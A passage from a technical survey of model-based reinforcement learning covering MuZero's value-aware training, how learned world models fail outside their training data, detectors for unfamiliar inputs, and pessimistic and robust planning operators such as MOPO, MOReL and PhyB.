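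Value-aware training changes which model errors count, but it still measures them on recorded transitions. The coefficient is therefore again infinite when a policy can leave the data's support. If the stay-or-jump log contains no jumps, the training loss doesn't depend on p.

### MuZero's training objective

MuZero is the best-known agent whose model only has to predict what planning uses. One network encodes the current observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, as a vector called the hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a policy.

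During training, MuZero encodes an observation from recorded play and runs the model forward for five steps, using the actions the agent really took. At each step the loss compares three predictions with targets:

- The target for the reward is the reward the agent observed.
- The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next few rewards plus a value estimate from a later search.
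- The target for the policy is the share of its simulations that the search devoted to each action.

MuZero's loss doesn't require the hidden state to match the real state or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Even so, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports that in Go, MuZero's search matched that of its predecessor, AlphaZero, which plans with the exact rules. This held even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. In Atari games, extra search helped much less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move.

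In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, when a simplified form of MuZero's loss is small, the proper value equivalence error is also small, but only for the policy that collects the data. The planning guarantee requires the error to be small for every deterministic policy. To narrow this gap, they also trained the model on stored past policies and their value functions, which slightly raised MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games.

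Losses of this kind can also be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one, even when data are plentiful. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models that predict several possible next states and are trained on random samples of them. Suppose the true p in stay-or-jump is 0.52, the log contains many jumps, and training compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of the state that followed. The values of G and the pit are 10 and 0, so the squared error is 100 whenever the two states differ. The correct model has an average loss of 49.9, but a model in which every jump reaches G has an average loss of 48. An agent trained this way would value jumping at 9 instead of 4.7 and jump when it should stay.

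The problem is that the loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of that variance, which requires at least two samples per prediction. MuZero's model avoids the problem because it is deterministic. It can represent the jump's outcome as a single hidden state whose value is the average, 5.2. Voelcker and colleagues prove that deterministic models are sufficient for one-step value predictions, although corrected random models performed better in some of their environments.

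### Relevant and irrelevant errors in a gridworld

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) directly tested how much the location of an error matters. Their agent moves on an 8-by-8 grid and must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the best decision: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, such as a colour that has no effect and an object that wanders at random.

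Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the relevant and irrelevant parts of the true dynamics, and trained seven neural networks. The same planner used each model to search four steps ahead in the main tests and two steps ahead with the networks, and scored the predicted states with the exact optimal values. The researchers then compared each model's success rate with its total prediction error and with its error on the six relevant numbers alone.

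Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. A perfect predictor of failure would score −1. Three of the noisy models show the difference:

| Noise added to | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

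The total errors in the last two rows differ by less than 1%. Even some relevant errors were harmless, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest square. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 squares left success at 97%, while noise of 0.25 squares reduced it to 69%. Relevant noise did more damage when the planner searched further ahead.

Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a fatal hazard. A model with noise on the colour succeeded 82% of the time, while one with the same amount of noise on an irrelevant number succeeded 97% of the time, even though the second model's total error was slightly higher. The two models had tied at 97% in the first task, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of their ranking. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*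 (2026) concludes more generally that a model's fidelity is relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes.

The correlation of −0.84 is due in large part to the experiment's design. The planner uses only the relevant numbers, so noise in the irrelevant ones couldn't have affected it, and Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the task. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, using a value function trained in a learned model, the estimate put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers. The resulting measure's correlation with success was −0.24, no better than that of total error. Mistakenly counting one irrelevant number as relevant weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

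Neither measure predicted success among the seven trained networks. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, whereas a useful error measure would have a negative correlation, but seven networks are too few to say much. The network with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. It had trained without the irrelevant numbers, and its rollouts drifted away from anything in its training data.

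A separate network, trained on 12,000 random moves, failed in a way that resembles stay-or-jump. An agent moving at random rarely picks up the key, so the network never learned what happens when it does. When the agent reached the key, the network predicted a value of only 0.19 for carrying it, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every imagined path to the goal therefore failed, and the agent never succeeded. The network's average errors were still small because picking up the key, though relevant, was too rare to affect even the relevant average.

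### Policies the model wasn't trained on

A planner that improves its policy must evaluate policies that differ from those in its data, and value-based training doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate for them. *What model does MuZero learn?* tested MuZero in deterministic versions of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data, since their errors grew as they predicted further ahead.

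To test the model on unfamiliar behaviour, the researchers listed every possible sequence of actions from each sampled state, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. They then compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

They then measured how this affects planning. MuZero's search normally concentrates on actions that its policy network favours. They removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model to isolate the model's contribution. In Cart Pole, the unguided search worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

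With the policy network's guidance restored, planning in the learned model improved on the network's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. It brought no improvement in Breakout. The guidance also kept the search among familiar actions, and in Cart Pole, value errors were smaller along the guided search's paths than along the unguided search's. Part of MuZero's success thus depends on rarely using its model to evaluate actions the agent wouldn't take. The researchers suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by finding new ones.

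Guei and colleagues studied how such errors affect MuZero's search by training it with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the search often continued past the end of the game or placed a stone on an occupied point. The pictures of these impossible positions were blurred, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game ended.

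MuZero's search also averages the values of many positions. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so averaging cancelled much of the error. In Pong, the errors were consistently in one direction, so averaging hardly changed them, but they stayed small enough for the agent to play well.

Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors accumulated deeper in the search tree. The model was the same for small and large searches, so whether it was good enough depended partly on the size of the search.

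Continued training can help the model keep up with a changing policy. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a world model to predict the outcome of each candidate action and a value network to estimate the chance of success from that outcome. A frozen world model's predictions became less accurate as the policy changed. Late in training, the agreement rate for the comparisons with the largest predicted differences was 53–64% with the frozen model and 88–93% with a model that kept learning from the agent's new transitions.

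## Measured performance of learned models outside their training data

An improving policy is only one way for a model to end up outside its training data. When a paper reports that a model generalises, or that it is brittle, the change it tested may be any of these:

- A new action in a familiar state, such as the jump in stay-or-jump.
- A new state, such as a block in a corner where nobody has pushed it before.
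- A changed appearance, such as a repainted table. The old transition probabilities still hold, provided that the encoder recognises the situation.
- Changed physics, such as a wet floor. The same action in the same state now leads somewhere else, so the old data describe the wrong transition probabilities.
- A new task. If only the reward differs, an accurate transition model stays accurate, but a new task usually brings new objects and rules too.

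### New states and changed appearance in PushT

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, compared several models on PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a target. All the models learned from the same recordings of an expert. Each test uses a starting image and a goal image taken 25 steps apart in one recorded trajectory, which guarantees that the goal is reachable. The planner has 50 steps to reach it in the simulator.

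The table gives success rates in percent for LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM, which also plans with image vectors. The starts and goals in the first column come from expert recordings. Those in the other columns come from recordings of a policy that acts at random, and each of the last three columns also changes one thing about the scene.

| Model | Expert recordings | Random recordings | Agent recoloured | Background recoloured | Block reshaped |
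|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94 | 51 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| PLDM | 78 | 51 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| DINO-WM | 92 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

DINO-WM lost most of its success in states produced by a random policy, falling to 20% with no change in colour. A random policy presumably leaves the agent and the block in arrangements that an expert rarely produces. Recolouring the agent then reduced DINO-WM's success only slightly, though it was already low. The other two models still succeeded half the time in the new states, but recolouring the agent or the background reduced their success to 12% or less.

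How much performance fell was hard to predict from the kind of change. PLDM still scored 52% when the agent had a new shape, but a new colour reduced its score to 8%. LeWorldModel kept working on green backgrounds and on those close to the original white, but failed on most red, blue and purple ones. The target in PushT is green, so Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies more on particular colour contrasts than on the geometry of the task.

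These results give little evidence about how the models perform when the physics changes. The platform can alter mass and friction, but this comparison changed neither. The closest changes were to the block's size and shape, which also affect how it turns when the agent pushes it.

Maes and colleagues also asked whether prediction error explains the failures. They measured the errors of LeWorldModel and PLDM on 256 trajectories at each of four levels of shift: the expert's training recordings, held-out expert recordings, random recordings, and random recordings with every visual and geometric feature varied at once. The errors grew as the shift increased, but within a level, successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors. They conclude that the failures are due more to unfamiliar inputs than to the size of the error.

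The experiment can't fully separate unfamiliarity from error, because they rise together from level to level. It does show that a small error is poor evidence that a particular plan will work. Some of the error may concern details that don't affect the decision. Measuring error between vectors can also hide the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder misplaces a red block in both the current image and the next one, the predicted vector can closely match the encoded one even though both are wrong.

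TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that also learns rewards and values, succeeded in only 12% of the expert-recording tests, against 75% for a policy that imitates the expert. When trained on a fixed log, its policy chose actions that took the imagined states into regions the training data did not cover, where the model's predictions were wrong. The same software performed well on other control tasks when it could collect its own data.

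### A world model on ten unseen tasks

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tested a model on environments it had never seen. They assembled MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, ranging from robot arms to Atari games, with the action and reward recorded at every step. They trained a 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. Every task has a live simulator, so they could compare the model's predictions with what happened.

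The model has two parts. A compressor turns each frame into a short code and back into an image, and a dynamics model predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. Hansen and Wang call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but doesn't match the environment. They distinguish three types:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the compressor gets the current frame wrong before the model has predicted anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may draw the agent and the goal in the right places but add the walls of a maze from its training data.
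- In an action-marginalised hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between examples and check whether the prediction error rises by at least 10%.
- In a scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout drifts into something impossible, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Each type of error would mislead a planner differently. If the model's walls are wrong, the planner solves a different maze. If the model ignores actions, every action appears to have the same value, so the planner has no basis for choosing.

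Hansen and Wang measured the compressor's image reconstruction quality at 38.3 dB on ten of the training tasks and 17.3 dB on the ten new ones. A drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error, so the squared error was more than a hundred times higher on the new tasks. The predicted videos for the new tasks were 12 dB worse than repeating the last frame.

Planning performance fell much less than one would expect from these figures. Hansen and Wang scored a sampling-based planner from 0 to 1, with random actions scoring 0.118. They then added 50 trajectories for each new task, collected in different ways, and trained the model further.

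| Data added for each new task | Reconstruction quality (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Collected by the agent itself | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 | 0.390 |

Without any new data, the planner scored 0.276 on the unfamiliar tasks, more than twice the score of random actions. The same model scored 0.256 on the ten familiar tasks, where its images were excellent. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but planning evidently didn't depend on image quality alone. Part of the 0.276 may come from a policy that imitates recorded actions, because the planner starts its search from the actions that policy suggests.

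Data from an idle or random agent roughly doubled the image quality in decibels but lowered the planning score. Such data show what a task looks like, but little of what a skilled agent would do. The imitating policy may also have learned to copy the useless actions in the data. When the agent collected its own data by seeking out places where it expected its model to hallucinate, its score came within about 10% of the score with expert or human data. Each score is based on only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

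Hansen and Wang argue that thin data coverage is the main cause of all three types of hallucination. In the tasks they mapped, the compressor's errors clustered at the edges of the region that the recordings covered. The data were also uneven across tasks, with the 20 largest supplying 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest 0.7%. Sampling evenly across tasks instead of frames made the model more sensitive to actions and improved its predicted videos by 0.9 dB on held-out recordings of the training tasks. It didn't improve reconstruction on the ten new tasks, because it can't add data missing from the recordings.

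Broader data can help with the compressor. The best of four existing compressors, all trained on far larger datasets, reached about 36.5 dB on both the familiar and the new tasks. The dynamics are harder to learn from general video because most videos don't record which actions were taken. The study used only simulated tasks and a fairly small model, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results carry over to much larger models or real robots.

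### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict new examples almost perfectly without having learned the rule that generates them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary motion, each from a different solar system. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems outside its training data.

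Vafa and colleagues then gave the network some of the true gravitational forces as further training and asked it to predict the rest, which should be easy for a network that already computes forces in order to predict motion. It predicted them poorly. When they searched for formulas that matched its force predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and some did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

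Networks trained on the board game Othello behaved similarly. Their preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information its original training required, much as a value-equivalent model keeps only the information its planner uses.

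Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that errors would build up less. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could see:

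- With two positions, which determine where the planet is and how fast it is moving, they could read the gravitational force from the network's internal activity almost exactly (R² of 0.999).
- With 100 positions, they could read the force less precisely (about 0.9), but could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly (0.998).

The network that saw more positions seems to have continued an ellipse, and it predicted orbits more accurately. Selecting the model with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant selecting the one without the force law.

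The difference would matter to a planner as soon as an action changed the orbit. If a spacecraft fires its engine, the ellipse that fits its earlier positions no longer describes its path, but a model that computes forces from the current position and velocity could in principle still predict it. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Finding the force inside a network also doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would do so.

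### Video models as judges of robot policies

The strongest evidence that learned models can be useful in unfamiliar situations comes from evaluating robot policies, which is easier than planning. Testing a policy on a physical robot takes many hours, so several groups test policies inside a video model instead. The model generates what the robot's cameras would show, the policy responds with an action, and this repeats until someone can judge whether the task succeeded. The groups then compare the estimated success rates with results from real trials.

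In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) compared predictions from Veo 2, a general video generator that they trained further on robot recordings, with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The trials covered five tasks and eight versions of a policy. The model ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes. To create unfamiliar scenes, the team edited a photograph to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and then built the same scenes in reality.

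For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce success the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, across only a handful of conditions. The model could also compare five policies under each kind of change, but less clearly for new objects, which all five handled badly. The videos helped explain one of these failures, in which the policy was told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl but reached for a familiar banana.

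The policies' training data did not include the soft toys and new objects, but the video model was trained on a vast amount of general video that may well have included many similar ones. The experiment therefore shows that a broadly trained model can predict how a more narrowly trained policy will perform in situations new to the policy. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict accurately in situations new to the model itself.

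Several smaller projects in 2026 also found close agreement with reality:

- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 across six general-purpose policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. Its model received each policy's whole action sequence in advance, so the policies never had to react to generated images.
- *ProWorld* (2026) did let the policies react, and reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. Its training data included failed attempts from a simulator, because invented successes can inflate the estimates.
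- *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on the recordings of a single policy that played with objects on its own, then used it to judge policies with quite different behaviour. The correlation was 0.88.

Human play was among the most useful data for Hansen and Wang, but in *PlayWorld* a model trained on human play did worst and often produced blurred predictions. *PlayWorld* suggests that varied data can hurt when it doesn't match what the tested policies do. As the coefficient C expresses, coverage depends on where a policy goes, so the same kind of data can be good for one purpose and poor for another.

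Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and the model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is perfect, but the worst policy's predicted rate equals the best policy's real rate. The predictions are good enough for choosing among the three policies, but not for deciding whether any is safe to use. Real models err in both directions. The Veo model's estimates were too low, while *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks look easier than they were.

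Errors can also cancel out. In *DreamTrue*, the model still had an average error of 7 points after further training, but this was split almost evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so the model was too optimistic by only 0.4 points overall.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 324,000 short clips from video models, chained into episodes of 20 to 30 clips each, and compared the outcomes with real robot runs. The test episodes used object layouts that the models hadn't seen, but the eight types of task were familiar. The models that kept following the robot's actions over a long episode gave the most reliable evaluations, and this mattered more than short-term visual realism.

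All these results depend on which policies the researchers chose. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. A policy trained inside the video model is likely to do both.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a model fails mainly where its data are thin, a warning signal could tell the planner when to distrust it. Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no labelled errors and no extra training:

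- The round-trip residual turns a predicted code into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the code has changed. Codes for unfamiliar scenes tend to change more.
- Flow instability uses the fact that the dynamics model forms each prediction by removing noise in several steps. It measures how much the model's estimate of the final result still moves in the later steps.
- Inter-seed variance repeats the same prediction from different random noise and measures how far the results spread.

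Scenes with a lot of movement raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the typical amount of motion in the task. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video. Hansen and Wang also tested how well the signals identify two kinds of failure. Each score below is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5.

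| Signal | Model ignores actions | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The amount of motion alone detected diverging scenes about as well as the proposed signals did. This may be partly because Hansen and Wang count a scene as diverging if the prediction is no better than repeating the last frame, which is very hard to beat when almost nothing moves. The signals are also divided by the amount of motion, which makes them large in those same scenes. The evidence is therefore stronger for ignored actions, where the signals clearly did better than motion.

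The 9,000 sequences were new, but they came from the 200 training tasks. On the ten unseen tasks, the average round-trip residual was about three times as high as on familiar ones, so it does respond to a new environment. Hansen and Wang don't report whether it can be used to distinguish good predictions from bad ones within those tasks, which planning there would require.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to detect a world model's errors. The network learns to remove noise added to real next states, given the current state. When applied to a world model's prediction, it estimates how far the prediction would have to move to become a plausible next state, and a large correction counts as a warning. Training doesn't use the world model's mistakes, so nobody has to label them.

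They tested the detector on DINO-WM in Wall and PointMaze, and counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median. On the same scale as before, the detector scored 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple statistical model of valid states. These scores are lower than Hansen and Wang's, but the test was different. Splitting at the median leaves many predictions close to the threshold, which are hard for any detector to classify.

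MEND can also show which parts of an image are wrong, and it did this better in PointMaze than in Wall. Moving predictions in the direction given by the network reduced their error by 6% in Wall and 3% in PointMaze. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether this correction leads to better plans. Their test recordings came from the same two environments as the training data, so they tested the detector on the model's ordinary errors and the drift of its long rollouts, but not in a new environment.

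The final version of MEND ignores the action, because including it didn't improve detection. It can therefore detect a predicted state that couldn't follow from the current one, but not one that could follow only from a different action. In stay-or-jump, if the log contains jumps with both outcomes, the detector would accept either G or the pit as a successor of S, even if the model had their odds badly wrong. If the log contains only stays, the detector should flag every predicted jump whether the true p is 0.1 or 0.9, so the warning would show that data are missing but not whether jumping is a good idea.

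Inter-seed variance has a different weakness, because it doesn't separate gaps in what the model has learned from randomness in the environment. If p were 0.5 and the model had learned this value exactly, half of its samples would lead to G and half to the pit, so the variance would be high even though the prediction was perfect.

Learned models often worked on new combinations of familiar things, such as another solar system, another arrangement of objects or another robot policy. They became unreliable where their training data were sparse, sometimes after only a change of colour. Researchers have validated the warning signals only on certain kinds of shift, mostly new recordings from familiar environments, so a low warning score is weak evidence that a model can be trusted under other kinds of shift.

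## Pessimistic planning and correction with real data

Even when a warning signal shows that data are thin, the planner still has to choose an action. It can assume that unfamiliar actions turn out badly, or it can use real transitions to correct the model's predictions. Both approaches change the Bellman update and therefore its fixed point. The new update often still contracts, but it is harder to determine how its fixed point relates to the true values.

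### Penalties and absorbing states

MOPO, an offline method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty u(s,a) from the reward wherever its model is uncertain. The model Bellman operator becomes

(T̂ᵤV)(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) − u(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

The penalty cancels out of the contraction proof just as the reward does, so this operator contracts by γ whatever the penalty is. Its fixed point is the optimal value in the model under the reduced reward.

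That value is a lower bound on real performance if the penalty is large enough. For a policy π that takes action a in state s, the gap between its penalised value in the model, Vᵤ^π, and its real value is

Vᵤ^π(s) − V^π(s) = −u(s,a) + γ Σ over s′ of { P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) } V^π(s′) + γ Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) { Vᵤ^π(s′) − V^π(s′) }

The last term is the same gap at later states. If the penalty is at least as large as the middle term at every state and action, no step adds anything positive to the gap, so the penalised value can't exceed the real one. A penalty of γδ(s,a)/(1−γ) is always enough, where δ(s,a) is the amount of probability the model misplaces among next states at that state and action.

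With this penalty, the real value of the planner's policy is at most 2U below that of any other policy, where U is the discounted total of the penalties that the other policy would incur in the model. U is small for a policy that keeps to accurately modelled actions, so single-policy coverage is enough for a pessimistic planner.

In stay-or-jump, the model overvalues jumping by 7.2, so a penalty of 7.2 would reduce the value of jumping to its true level of 0.9. But any penalty above 3.1 is enough to make the agent stay, because 8.1 − 3.1 = 5, the value of staying. With a penalty of 4, the agent stays even though it still overvalues jumping at 4.1.

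If jumps really succeeded 90% of the time, the same penalty would lose the agent 3.1 in value. The log contains no jumps in either case, so no penalty computed from it can be right in both. Too much caution can also lose more than too little. Suppose staying gave a reward of only 0.1 per step, or 1 in total, while the value of jumping could be anything from 0 to 9. A planner with a heavy penalty would stay, avoiding a possible loss of 1 but missing a possible gain of 8.

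MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues also introduced in 2020, makes a sharper distinction by using the disagreement within a group of models to classify state-action pairs as known or unknown. In the planner's model, every unknown action leads to an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and which gives a low reward forever. The altered model is still a Markov decision process, so value iteration still converges. Its fixed point is a lower bound on the true values if the model is accurate for known actions and the absorbing state is worth no more than any state an unknown action could really lead to. When rewards can't be negative, an absorbing state worth 0 always meets the second condition. If MOReL classed the jump as unknown, it would give jumping a value of 0 and choose to stay, whatever p the model predicted.

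### The worst model in a set

A robust planner works with a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. Let 𝒰(s,a) be that set for one state and action. The robust Bellman operator uses whichever member gives the lowest expected next value:

(T_rob V)(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ × min over P′ in 𝒰(s,a) of Σ over s′ of P′(s′) V(s′) }

This operator also contracts by γ. If two value tables differ by at most d, their expected next values differ by at most d under every member of the set, so their minimums over the set also differ by at most d. Its fixed point V_rob is therefore unique. V_rob is the best value that any policy can guarantee when the worst member of each set applies at every step.

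If the true probabilities belong to the set at every state and action, the real update for the robust planner's policy gives at least as much as the robust update. Applying the real update to V_rob therefore never lowers it. Repeating the real update converges to the policy's real value, which must then be at least V_rob. This argument fails if the true probabilities lie outside the set. In stay-or-jump, a planner that allows any p between 0.8 and 1 values jumping at 7.2 and jumps, although jumping is really worth 0.9.

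In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, Shi and Chi (2022) define the set as all distributions within a certain radius of an estimate, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how surprising outcomes from one distribution would be to someone who expected another. With an estimate of 0.9, a radius above about 0.39 includes values of p low enough to make the agent stay, but the radius must be at least about 1.76 to include the true value of 0.1.

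KL sets also cannot give any probability to an outcome that the estimate rules out. If the model predicted that every jump reaches G, a KL set of any size would contain only that prediction, and the robust planner would jump without allowing for a miss.

Shi and Chi close this gap with an additional penalty that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times an action appears in the data. If an action never appears, the penalty is large enough to reduce its value to 0, as in MOReL when the absorbing state has a value of 0. They prove that the operator still contracts by γ with this penalty.

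The guarantee concerns the best worst-case value over the set of models, because the aim is to find policies that keep working if the environment changes after the data were collected. The data must cover every state and action that the optimal robust policy would visit under any model in the set. This is a weaker requirement than the full coverage assumed in earlier analyses of such algorithms, but stronger than covering one policy's visits in one environment. Once there are enough data, the bound on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

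Robust planning can also be too pessimistic because it picks the worst member separately for each state and action. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether the wind blows from the left or the right, and one jump fails in a left wind while another fails in a right wind. One of the jumps always works, but the robust operator evaluates both as if they fail. Shi and Chi note that choosing separately keeps the worst case tractable to compute.

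### A pessimistic operator that may not contract

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) propose PhyB, a softer version of the worst case, in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. They train 100 models and repeatedly draw 10. For each state and action, PhyB computes the expected next value qᵢ under each of the 10 models, keeps the 5 lowest, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(−qᵢ/λ). Raising λ moves the result from nearly the lowest value toward the plain average of the five.

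These weights depend on the values that the planner is updating, which complicates the contraction proof. Let Δ be the largest difference between the models' expected next values at any state and action. Lin and colleagues' theorem describes the operator as a γ-contraction, but their proof gives a factor of

γ × (1 + Δ/(2λ))

which is below 1 only if λ is greater than γΔ/(2(1−γ)).

The update can expand the distance between two value tables. In one example, γ = 0.9, λ = 1, and two models predict different next states for the same action. If the current values of those states are 0 and 2.4, their weighted average is 0.200. If the values are 0.1 and 2.3, it is 0.319. The two value tables differ by at most 0.1, but after discounting their updates differ by 0.108. The average rises because the lower value increases and because the narrower gap shifts weight towards the more optimistic model.

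The experiments used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.33, for which the proof requires the models' expected next values to agree within about 0.007 everywhere. The rewards that Sims and colleagues measured on some of these benchmarks imply values in the hundreds, so the models almost certainly didn't meet this condition.

A simple change would restore the contraction. The weights minimise the sum of αᵢqᵢ + λαᵢ log αᵢ, where αᵢ is the weight on model i. If the planner used the minimum value of this sum, −λ log Σ exp(−qᵢ/λ), instead of the weighted average, the update would contract by a factor of γ for any λ, because changing every qᵢ by at most some amount changes this expression by no more than that amount. The planner would be a little more pessimistic, since the expression can be up to λ log 5 below the lowest of the five values.

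PhyB's lower bound also depends on the true model being among those drawn. Even when it is, the paper's bound allows the estimated return to exceed the real one by up to λγ log(5)/(1−γ), about 53 with these settings. Lin and colleagues consider the assumption easy to satisfy with enough data and a large pool of models. But a trained network never exactly equals the true dynamics, and the bound loosens sharply when the true model is missing. If there is a 1% chance that it is missing, and 1% of the probability is misplaced when it is, the allowed overestimate grows by about 196 for rewards no larger than 1, although no return could then exceed 100.

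PhyB nevertheless works well. It averaged 91.0 across 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best of nine other methods and 65.1 for MOReL. In the HalfCheetah and Hopper training runs that Lin and colleagues plotted, its estimated return stayed at or below the real one. When a condition of the proof fails, the proof no longer applies, but the algorithm doesn't necessarily diverge.

Pessimism also lowered scores on three datasets that included expert behaviour. PhyB scored between 114 and 120 when it drew five models and kept all of them, but between 106 and 113 when it drew twelve and kept the five most pessimistic.

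### Disagreement, error and smooth value functions

All these methods need an estimate of the model's error, and most get it from an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The guarantee for penalties requires an upper bound on the error, but ensemble disagreement measures only how much the models differ, so it misses any error they share.

Suppose five models of stay-or-jump predict p as 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, while the true value is 0.1. The predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.034 but an average error of 0.8. A planner that uses only the most pessimistic model still values jumping at 7.65. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation makes the agent stay only if the penalty coefficient is above about 91, and nothing in the log would justify choosing such a number. If the models were tables that all used the same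 default for untried actions, their predictions for those actions would be identical, so the standard deviation would be zero and no coefficient would help.

Neural networks often disagree more where they have no data, as Ni and colleagues' reward models did on the slot-machine arm missing from their log. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning even when its size is a poor guide to the size of the error. As further evidence, Lin and colleagues note that PhyB's values drop whenever its models' predictions spread apart. But PhyB favours the models with the lowest values, so a wider spread tends to lower its estimates whether or not the models are wrong.

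Randomness in the environment can also distort the estimate. Lin and colleagues tested a currency-trading task with a fluctuating exchange rate and data from a random policy. PhyB scored 101.6 and MOPO scored 64.7, possibly because MOPO's penalty treated ordinary price movements as a lack of knowledge. TD3+BC, which uses no model and keeps its policy close to the data, scored 100.4, so pessimism about a model wasn't essential to a good score.

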